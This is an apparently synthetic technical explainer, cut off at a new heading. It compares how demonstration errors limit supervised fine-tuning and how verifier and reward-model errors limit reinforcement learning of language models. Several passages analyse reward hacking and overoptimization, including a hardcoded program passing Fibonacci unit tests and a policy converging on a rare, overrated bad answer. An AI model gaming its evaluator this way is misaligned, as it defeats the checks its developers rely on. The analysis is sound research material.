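# Data Quality and Reward Quality in Post-Training: What Limits Supervised Fine-Tuning and What Limits Reinforcement Learning

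## How the two methods learn, and what quality means in each

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of general writing. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, federal money for faith groups and plant breeders' rights.

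Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores answers the model produces itself and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most developers use both, usually with SFT first. RL from human feedback became widely known through ChatGPT. Since the release of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, developers have used RL far more for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

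SFT needs good examples and RL needs a reliable evaluator. Both cost money, so it matters which one is limiting a model. How each method handles a mistake helps explain how either could be the limit.

### Imitating demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt $x$ together with an example answer $y$, written by a person or by another model. For each demonstration, SFT minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

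where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference, as Lambert explains, is that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every token of the demonstrated answer is a target, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If a demonstration solves an equation in twelve lines and drops a minus sign in line nine, the model is trained to reproduce the wrong sign and the three lines that build on it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several training methods with one formula, in which each method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. Whoever builds the dataset therefore has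 to decide beforehand which answers the model should imitate.

The loss on a token is also larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. A demonstration in an unfamiliar style can therefore produce a large loss on tokens that have nothing to do with correctness.

### Preference labels and reward models

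People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference label records such a judgement. To turn a pile of these labels into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden strength $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

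When two answers have equal strength, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. With a gap of 1, the judge prefers the stronger answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both strengths doesn't change them. The model allows for inconsistent judges by predicting that some labels will favour the weaker answer.

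A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training loss on one label is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected. According to Lambert, developers commonly make only one pass over the labels to avoid overfitting. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer, including kinds of answer that no judge compared. This makes it useful in RL, but the labels provide the least support for its scores on those kinds of answer.

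### Reinforcement learning with a KL budget

In RL the model under training goes by the name of policy, because it is a distribution over possible answers. Each answer sampled from it is a rollout. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the average running over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model that came out of SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far the policy has moved from it: the value is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model found unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets a price on this movement and so, indirectly, a KL budget. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for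 the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the two sides differ only by a factor, $1/Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one. If the evaluator overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's odds against a correctly scored rival rise by a factor of about 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and about 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. A weaker KL penalty (smaller $\beta$) therefore magnifies scoring mistakes. This can lead to overoptimization, where more training against an imperfect score no longer raises true quality or even lowers it. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the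 KL penalty because they consider checkable rewards less prone to this problem.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) comes out of the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Write $s(y)$ for the amount by which the policy's log-probability for answer $y$ exceeds the reference model's. What remains is then a loss on the policy itself:

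$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

DPO learns from preference labels with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest where the policy's current ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when an annotator mislabels a pair that the policy already ranks correctly, the mistaken label gets more weight than a correct one would.

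### The group-normalised advantage

Much current RL on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good an answer the policy should be expected to give. GRPO gets its baseline by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Take a group of $G$ rollouts, and let $\bar r$ be the mean of their scores and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. If rollout $i$ has the score $r_i$, its advantage is

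$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

and every token of the rollout receives that same number. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, while a clipping rule cuts off the incentive once a token's probability has already moved far enough in the wanted direction. In its own training run *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

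A group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong, shows how a scoring error spreads. The correct scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If the evaluator rejects the second right answer, the scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Situation | Scores | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
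| Two right, two wrong, all marked correctly | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Same answers, one right answer marked wrong | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Same answers, one wrong answer marked right | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| All four wrong, all marked correctly | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All four wrong, one marked right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

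The rejected answer now gets a push down instead of up. The pushes on the other three answers also change, although the evaluator marked all three correctly. The push on the remaining right answer becomes 73% stronger, and the pushes on the two wrong answers become 42% weaker. One marking error therefore alters the signal for the whole group, whereas a faulty demonstration in SFT leaves the loss terms of the other demonstrations unchanged.

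The last two rows matter more for hard problems. When all four answers are wrong and correctly marked, they get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. (Some implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) But if one of them is mistakenly marked correct, the update pushes the policy strongly towards that wrong answer.

These figures use the population form of the standard deviation. The sample form, which divides by $G-1$, gives +1.5 and −0.5 in the second row. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect the estimate. The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. Lambert points out that without the division, a hard prompt with one rare success counts for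 less. The second row then becomes +0.75 and −0.25. The error still changes the mean, so it still affects all four answers.

### Verifiers, rubrics and their mistakes

A verifier is any procedure that marks an answer right or wrong. RL that uses a verifier to score answers is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the verifier usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this reward as 1 if the output is equivalent to the labelled answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs unit tests.

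A false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. Lambert illustrates unit tests with a Fibonacci function checked at positions 0, 1 and 10. A program that returns 0 and 1 for the first two positions and 55 for every other position passes all three checks. A false negative is a right answer that the evaluator rejects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, mention a checker that compares strings of characters. If the answer key contains $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, this checker would reject $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$, which is the same number.

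*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, from its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. One minus the sum of these rates is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives has an index of 0.7. But on a prompt where only one rollout in twenty is right, about 70% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers are far more common than right ones.

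Many tasks have no answer key and no tests. For these, developers write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a judging model check each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, with faults counted as negative weights, divided by the total of the positive weights. A medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for the dose, and subtract 2 for needless alarm. A perfect answer scores 1, but it scores 0.375 if the judging model overlooks the drug and 0.625 if it overlooks the dose. The judging model makes one error in either case, so how often it agrees with a better judge on individual criteria does not fully describe the signal that GRPO receives.

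Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. Random error is unrelated to the content of the answer, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic error recurs for a recognisable kind of answer, as when a judging model favours long replies or a test suite omits negative numbers. Collecting more labels averages out random error but not systematic error. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from models as the reverse. In RL, systematic error is more worrying than random error, because a policy that keeps sampling can come across a kind of answer that is wrongly rewarded and then produce it more often.

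Even when errors are random, their rate doesn't fully determine their effect. Plesner and colleagues compared three ways of flipping test results at the same rate: one test at a time, all the tests of one rollout, or every result in the group at once. Each answer has the same expected score in all three cases, but the advantages differ because normalisation is nonlinear. Flipping a whole group turns scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 1, 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage, whereas flipping one rollout gives the uneven values in the table.

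### What counts as good data

People who call a dataset "high quality" may mean that its answers are correct, in both their steps and their results. They may also mean that it has good coverage, so that its prompts resemble the tasks the model will later be given. For example, a flawless set of algebra solutions does little to improve a model's answers about contract law.

In RL, a problem's difficulty matters separately from the correctness of its answer key. A group of four rollouts provides a training signal only if its scores differ. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the scores differ in 87.5% of groups. If it solves the problem one time in fifty, they differ in about 8%. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, which can mean discarding problems whose answer keys are correct.

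The last meaning of quality is closeness to what the model itself would write, which can be measured by the probability the model gives to the demonstration. *DeepSeekMath* separates closeness from correctness by comparing two versions of a small model. One trained on correct answers sampled from the initial model, and the other on correct answers sampled from the current model as training went on. Both sets were filtered by the same kind of rule-based check. The two versions did about equally well early on, but the one trained on fresh samples later did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks. Closeness and correctness can also conflict, since an expert's solution may be correct but unlike anything the model would write.

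### What counts as a good reward

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the true order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that the spread of scores also matters. It defines spread as the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy is likely to give. If one reward model scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, both are equally accurate on that pair, but the first gives the policy only a very weak signal. (GRPO enlarges small gaps by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also enlarges any noise in the scores.) Spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. The quality of a reward model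 therefore cannot be judged separately from the policy it trains.

Resistance to exploitation is the degree to which an evaluator stays accurate on the answers that training makes common. It is harder to measure than either of the other two because a fixed test set, collected before training, contains few of these answers. A reward model may rank 90% of ordinary pairs correctly and still fail badly on the odd, high-scoring answers that the policy drifts towards.

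### Defining a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the input whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would raise final performance most. One could identify it by training and measuring a baseline model, repeating the run once with better demonstrations and the same evaluator and once with a better evaluator and the same demonstrations, and comparing the gains. However, correcting one demonstration in a hundred and replacing the whole verifier are not improvements of equal size. The comparison therefore needs a common unit, and cost is the obvious choice.

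Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, fix a total number of labelled examples and vary the fraction that goes to SFT, with the rest going to RL. They argue that labels are a reasonable unit of budget because human annotation costs about 50 cents to a dollar per example, while the computing cost of training on one is at most about three hundredths of a cent. They look for a near-optimal region, which is the set of splits whose results lie within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the region is wide, moving labels from one stage to the other changes little, and neither stage is a sharp bottleneck at that budget. The study varies the number of labels each stage gets but not their accuracy.

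The bottleneck can also change during training. If every rollout on a set of problems is wrong, even a perfect verifier returns only zeros, so improving the verifier would not help. A few demonstrations that bring the policy to its first successes would help more. Once successes are common, the verifier's mistakes start to matter.

The two inputs also overlap. A reward model is trained on labelled data, and an answer key is a set of labels, so an error in the key makes the verifier wrong however carefully it compares expressions. *DeepSeekMath* took its RL questions from the SFT dataset and used rule-based correctness checks to label the reward model's training data. Verifiers can also affect SFT data. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, a verifier discards those that fail its check, and the rest become demonstrations for SFT, so a false positive becomes a faulty demonstration.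 Because a label error can enter at one stage and do damage at another, it is too simple to start by assuming that data limits SFT and rewards limit RL.

No single kind of evidence settles the matter. Theory can distinguish errors that slow learning from errors that redirect it, but only under assumptions such as exact gradients. Experiments that plant known errors can establish cause and effect, but planted errors tend to be tidier than natural ones. Plesner and colleagues, for example, drew fresh noise each time a prompt came up, and they state that this does not model a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes. Measuring real evaluators shows how often and where they fail, but not how those failures would affect training. Comparisons of SFT and RL at equal cost most closely match the definition of a bottleneck, though each holds for particular models, tasks and budgets. Developers'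 accounts cover the largest systems but seldom include a run in which only one input changed.

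## What theory predicts about errors in demonstrations and in rewards

### Copied errors

Take one kind of question, and let $D(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrations that give answer $y$ to it. Averaged over the demonstrations, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y D(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(D)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training can't change it. The second part is zero only when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators did. If 20% of the demonstrations are wrong, a perfectly fitted model that samples its answers is wrong 20% of the time. Adding more demonstrations of the same quality moves the model's error rate closer to 20% rather than to zero.

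Developers can avoid some of these errors by taking the model's most likely answer instead of sampling, but how many they avoid depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. If 80% of the demonstrations for every question are right, the most likely answer is always right. But suppose the annotators share a misconception about negative numbers, so that all the demonstrations are wrong for the 20% of questions that involve negative numbers and right for the rest. The most likely answer to those questions is then wrong, so the model still gets 20% of all questions wrong.

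A minority error can also survive if its wording varies less than that of the right answers. Suppose the right answers to a question come in ten wordings with a probability of 8% each, while the wrong answer always has the same wording and a probability of 20%. The most likely text is then wrong, even though right answers have a probability of 80% in total. Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote on their final results would fix this case, but not the one with negative numbers.

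The argument assumes that the model fits each kind of question perfectly and separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so it may apply the majority's method to questions where the demonstrators slipped, or apply a misconception to questions where no demonstrator held it.

### Compounding errors

Even when every demonstration is correct, mistakes can compound in long answers. In SFT the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. After one mistake, that text is unlike what the model saw in training, so further mistakes become more likely. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that when a program learns by copying an expert's actions, the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. A program that departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps makes about $\varepsilon H$ departures, and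 each can spoil up to $H$ steps.

For example, suppose an answer earns one point per correct step, the model has a 0.1% chance of departing from the demonstrator at each step, and everything after a departure earns nothing. The expected loss is 4.9 points in an answer of 100 steps and 18.8 points in one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this quadratic growth is not inevitable. The older analysis counted wrong steps, whereas theirs used the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses and which adds up evidence over the whole sequence. They assumed an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The table gives their upper bounds, without constants, on how far the learner falls short of that expert. $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner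 can choose from, and $|\Pi_h|$ is the largest number available at any one step.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total of at most $R$, whatever the length | $R \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $HR \log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert / n$ |
| Up to one point per step | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H^2 \log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert / n$ |

A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so the left-hand column applies. If the only reward is one point for a correct final result, the bound doesn't grow with length. However, the people and models that write demonstrations don't always solve a problem the same way. Foster and colleagues found that with such variable experts, quadratic growth can return when every step earns reward, unless the learner can recover from a bad step with little loss of reward. In their experiments, the imitator did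 no worse at a simulated walking task or an Atari game as length increased. Results from simplified language-generation tests were mostly similar, though less clear.

These bounds measure how far the model is from the expert, who may be a poor one. Foster and colleagues don't assume the expert is optimal. Their result weakens the case that the model's own mistakes compound over long answers, but the model is still trained to imitate the demonstrators' mistakes.

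### Scores inverted at random

RL gets fresh answers and fresh scores at every step, so scoring errors can cancel out over time. Plesner and colleagues worked out a simple case, in which the evaluator inverts the scores of a whole group of rollouts with probability $p$. Each score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 becomes $1 - r_i$, and the group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $1 - \bar r$. An answer's distance from the mean changes from $r_i - \bar r$ to $-(r_i - \bar r)$, while the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages $A$ therefore turn into $-A$, and on average they are

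$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

At $p = 0.2$, the average push keeps its direction but has only 60% of its clean strength. It falls to zero at $p = 0.5$ and reverses above that. Before clipping, the gradient shrinks by the same factor because it is a weighted sum of the advantages.

The advantages also become noisier. Each has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times its clean size. At $p = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 0.8 times the clean size and the mean is 0.6 times. At $p = 0.4$, they are 0.98 and 0.2 times. Averaging out the noise to the same relative precision therefore takes more than 13 times as many groups at $p = 0.4$ as at $p = 0.2$.

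The result holds only for errors that invert the whole group, because normalisation is nonlinear. If the evaluator flips each answer's reward independently, the advantages shrink by an amount that depends on how many answers in the group are right. At $p = 0.2$, the right answers in a group of four keep on average 63% of their clean advantage if two of the four are right, and 57% if only one is. When all four are wrong, inverting the whole group leaves every advantage at zero, but independent flips push the policy towards whichever wrong answers the evaluator accepted. Over many groups these pushes cancel, provided the evaluator is equally likely to accept every wrong answer.

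The identity also fails when rewards include a format penalty. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a program without a proper code block scored −0.25, and the noise didn't change that penalty. Inverting scores of 1, 0 and −0.25 gives 0, 1 and −0.25, so the badly formatted answer scores lowest with or without the inversion. The policy therefore learns to write code blocks even at $p = 0.5$.

Clipping matters because developers often take several training steps on the same batch of rollouts. At the first step, no token's probability has changed, so the identity holds exactly. At later steps, some probabilities have changed beyond the clipping limits, where positive and negative advantages no longer have equal and opposite effects. The average objective then gains a term that pulls those probabilities back towards the limits, even at $p = 0.5$. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also rescales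 each gradient by its recent size, so a gradient with 60% of its clean strength may not produce a step 60% as large.

Real evaluators seldom make false passes and false failures equally often. Plesner and colleagues therefore also considered two independent random events. One turns every pass in the group into a failure, with probability $a$, and the other turns every failure into a pass, with probability $b$. If only one happens, all the scores become equal and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, the scores are inverted. The average advantage is $(1 - a - b)A$, where $A$ is the advantage under the correct scores and $1 - a - b$ is Youden's index.

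### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues reached the same index, which they call $J$, and followed its effect through a whole training run. $J$ is the true positive rate (the share of right answers the verifier accepts) minus the false positive rate. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. After normalisation, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For large groups and small steps, this leads to

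$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

with learning rate $\eta$. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy only drifts at random. If it is below zero, the policy unlearns the task until all its answers are wrong. Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise above the threshold as "rate, not fate".

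A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.6$. On a hard prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time, 86% of the accepted answers are wrong. The policy still improves, because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

The same verifier could instead select demonstrations for SFT. A model that copied the accepted answers perfectly would be right 14% of the time. Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and SFT would triple the odds of a right answer each round, raising accuracy to 32%, 59%, 81% and 93% over the next four rounds. With a perfect verifier, accuracy would reach 100% in one round. The verifier's errors therefore lower accuracy much more when a developer filters once than when training uses the verifier repeatedly.

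Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice the compute of a perfect one. Their equation implies a somewhat larger increase, because noise changes $\sigma$ as well as $J$. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, learning runs at 28% of its noise-free speed when the policy is right 5% of the time, 61% when it is right half the time, and 39% when it is right 95% of the time. Going from 5% to 95% takes about 2.2 times as long as with a perfect verifier, compared with 1.7 times if we only divide by $J$.

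False positives mainly slow the start of training, because they raise $\sigma$ most when nearly all answers are wrong, while false negatives mainly slow the end. If there are any false negatives, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ rather than $1/t^2$. The difference in timing may explain why false positives did more harm in the paper's short runs, which began with a weak model. Because every real run has a limited length, slower improvement usually means lower final accuracy.

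A KL penalty changes the end point, because the policy settles where the push from the scores balances the pull towards the reference model. If $J$ is positive, the policy's final error rate is below the reference model's but above zero, and a weaker signal leaves the policy closer to the reference model. With or without the penalty, $w$ stays at 1 if the policy never produces a right answer.

The most doubtful assumption is that the verifier accepts all wrong answers equally often. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 26% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one unusual kind that makes up 5% of the wrong answers. The overall false positive rate is still about 30%, and $J$ is still about 0.6. As the ordinary wrong answers disappear, the unusual kind makes up a growing share of the rest, so the false positive rate rises towards 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.1. The equation allows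 both rates to change over time, so a verifier that has a good measured $J$ at the start can become harmful later.

### A rare answer with too high a score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of this danger in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the evaluator likes.

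| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst answer gets the highest reward, but an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this. The reward correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model, because answer 3 is so rare.

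Gans applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and gives the two extremes, an average quality of 0.743 before training and 0.4 in the limit of very small $\beta$ (a very weak penalty). The values in between follow from the same formula:

| $\beta$ | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 3 | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
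| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.401 |

Quality rises at first because training moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1. Once answer 2 has almost no probability left, training mainly moves probability from answer 1 to answer 3, whose reward is 0.02 points higher. This is a small example of overoptimization. An SFT model trained on samples from the starting model would give answer 3 about 2% of the time, however long the training lasted.

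Gans's general formula shows that a spurious preference lowers true quality only if the preferred feature tends to be stronger in worse answers. In the three-answer case, the feature is strongest where quality is lowest. If an evaluator instead likes a greeting that is equally common in good and bad answers, the greeting's effect on quality cancels out of the formula, and quality rises as it would under a correct reward with a larger $\beta$. The preference wastes some of the KL budget but doesn't lead the policy towards bad answers.

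The same formula would also have raised answer 3 from 2% to nearly 100% if it had been the best of the three. This is how RL can do better than the demonstrators, and it is hard to remove the risk without losing that ability.

The example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs may not. The policy also has to sample the overrated answer. An answer with a probability of 2% would appear in about 73% of groups of 64 rollouts, but one with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear.

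### When checking is easier than producing

If rewards carry this risk, it isn't obvious why anyone should train a reward model on preference labels instead of training the policy on the labels directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and that the policy's own samples add none. RL also has no obvious advantage in teaching a language model to recover from its mistakes, since the model can't take back tokens it has already generated.

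RL on a learned reward and direct training on preference labels provably lead to the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. With a reference model included, RL on a learned reward and DPO have the same solution, provided the policy can represent it. Under these conditions, a wrong preference label would therefore do the same damage by either route.

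In practice, RL on a learned reward often does better. Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many problems, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For instance, checking that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding them takes a search. Learning a simple checking rule takes fewer labels than learning a complex policy. RL then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple checking rule, which are far fewer than all possible policies.

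Swamy and colleagues tested rival explanations by training small Pythia language models to summarise text, using the same optimiser for both routes. They found evidence against the view that RL does better only because it stays closer to the reference model, because sampling makes the computation easier, or because a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They describe their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which does not rule out the others playing some part.

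If they are right, the value of a label depends on the task. When checking an answer is much easier than writing one, labels are more useful for training an evaluator. When checking is about as hard as writing, as with a legal strategy that plays out over years, that advantage disappears. The argument also holds only if the simple rule is the correct one. "Longer answers are better" is simpler than "better-reasoned answers are better", and both may fit a small set of labels. If a reward model learned the first rule, RL would search among policies that are optimal for length.

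### Small, hard sets for SFT and large ones for RL

Developers commonly prefer a small, carefully chosen dataset for SFT and a large one for RL. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) derives a similar pattern from linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, $y = \langle w, x\rangle$, and a simplified transformer estimates the hidden weights $w$ in several steps. In pretraining, the inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The final test places more emphasis on the weak directions. SFT corrects the model's estimate at every step. The analysis replaces RL with outcome supervision, which corrects only the last estimate.

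The theory can be solved exactly for SFT. In the directions that the new data covers, the model adopts what the data implies, and in all other directions it keeps what it learned in pretraining. SFT therefore benefits most from hard examples, meaning those that lie in directions where the pretrained model makes its largest errors. If the new data also weakly covers other directions, it starts to overwrite what pretraining got right.

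Javanmard and colleagues simulated this with 400 dimensions, 200 of them neglected. As the number of SFT prompts grew, the test error first fell and then rose. Part of the rise is a known effect in regression, where error peaks when the number of examples matches the number of dimensions to fit. But with a small spillover (a variance of 0.01 in the other directions), even very large datasets didn't bring the error back down to its lowest value. A smaller nonzero spillover interferes more than a larger one because the solution depends on the inverse of the new data's variance.

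Outcome supervision behaves differently because each step multiplies the remaining error. In one dimension, if every step multiplies it by $m$, the loss after $k$ steps is $\tfrac{1}{2}m^{2k}$ and its slope is $k\,m^{2k-1}$. For $k = 3$, the slope is 0.09 at $m = 0.5$ and 22.8 at $m = 1.5$. A learning rate small enough for the steep case makes very slow progress in the flat one. Outcome supervision therefore needs many examples and many training steps, and it works best on tasks that the model has already partly learned. Experiments with a small GPT-2-style transformer showed the same contrast, with more data eventually making SFT worse while outcome supervision kept improving. However, SFT ran for only 100 training steps and outcome supervision for 12,000.

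This result can't show that RL tolerates bad labels. Javanmard and colleagues mention that in RL the amount of feedback often matters more than the quality of the labels, but in their model every SFT target and every final answer is correct, and "quality" refers only to the choice of inputs. Outcome supervision also gives the learner the full correct answer, whereas a reward is a single number. They point out that it leaves out sampling, advantages and policy gradients.

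The advice to choose hard examples also needs a limit. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that hard problems are not necessarily useful, and places useful difficulty between problems the base model always fails and problems it always solves. Rad and colleagues' equation supports this for RL, since with a perfect verifier the policy improves about 12 times as fast on a problem it gets right half the time as on one it gets right 5% of the time. In the linear model, no correct demonstration is too hard to learn from, but a language model may gain little from a proof that uses ideas absent from its earlier training.

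### The predicted asymmetry

SFT copies errors in demonstrations, while RL can seek out errors in rewards. Which is worse depends on the kind of error. A random error in the demonstrations stays in the distribution that SFT aims at, although taking the likeliest answer can hide it. A random error in the rewards mostly slows learning down. With systematic error the order reverses. SFT repeats a rare fault about as often as the demonstrators committed it, but RL can turn a rare, overrated answer into the usual one. Each of these predictions has conditions:

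| Result | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| SFT copies the demonstrators' error rate | A perfect fit, and sampling from the model without changes |
| Length need not multiply imitation errors | The learner can represent the expert, who always acts the same way; the same parameters serve every step |
| Average advantage of $(1-2p)A$ | Fresh noise that inverts whole groups; no format penalties; no clipping |
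| The sign of $J$ decides the direction | Small steps; equal acceptance of all wrong answers; some right answers to begin with |
| A rare, overrated answer takes over | The exact optimum, and a weak KL penalty |
| RL pays where checking is easier | The simple rule that fits the labels is also the right one |
| SFT favours small, hard sets and RL large ones | Linear regression with correct labels; no sampling in the RL stage |

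The assumption of fresh noise fails when an answer key contains a wrong entry, which is common. Suppose 10% of the entries are wrong. Averaged over the dataset, $J$ is still well above zero. But for a prompt with a wrong entry, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches the key, so $J$ is negative every time that prompt comes up. If the policy ever produces the matching answer, further training on the prompt makes that answer more likely.

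## Experiments that put errors into demonstrations

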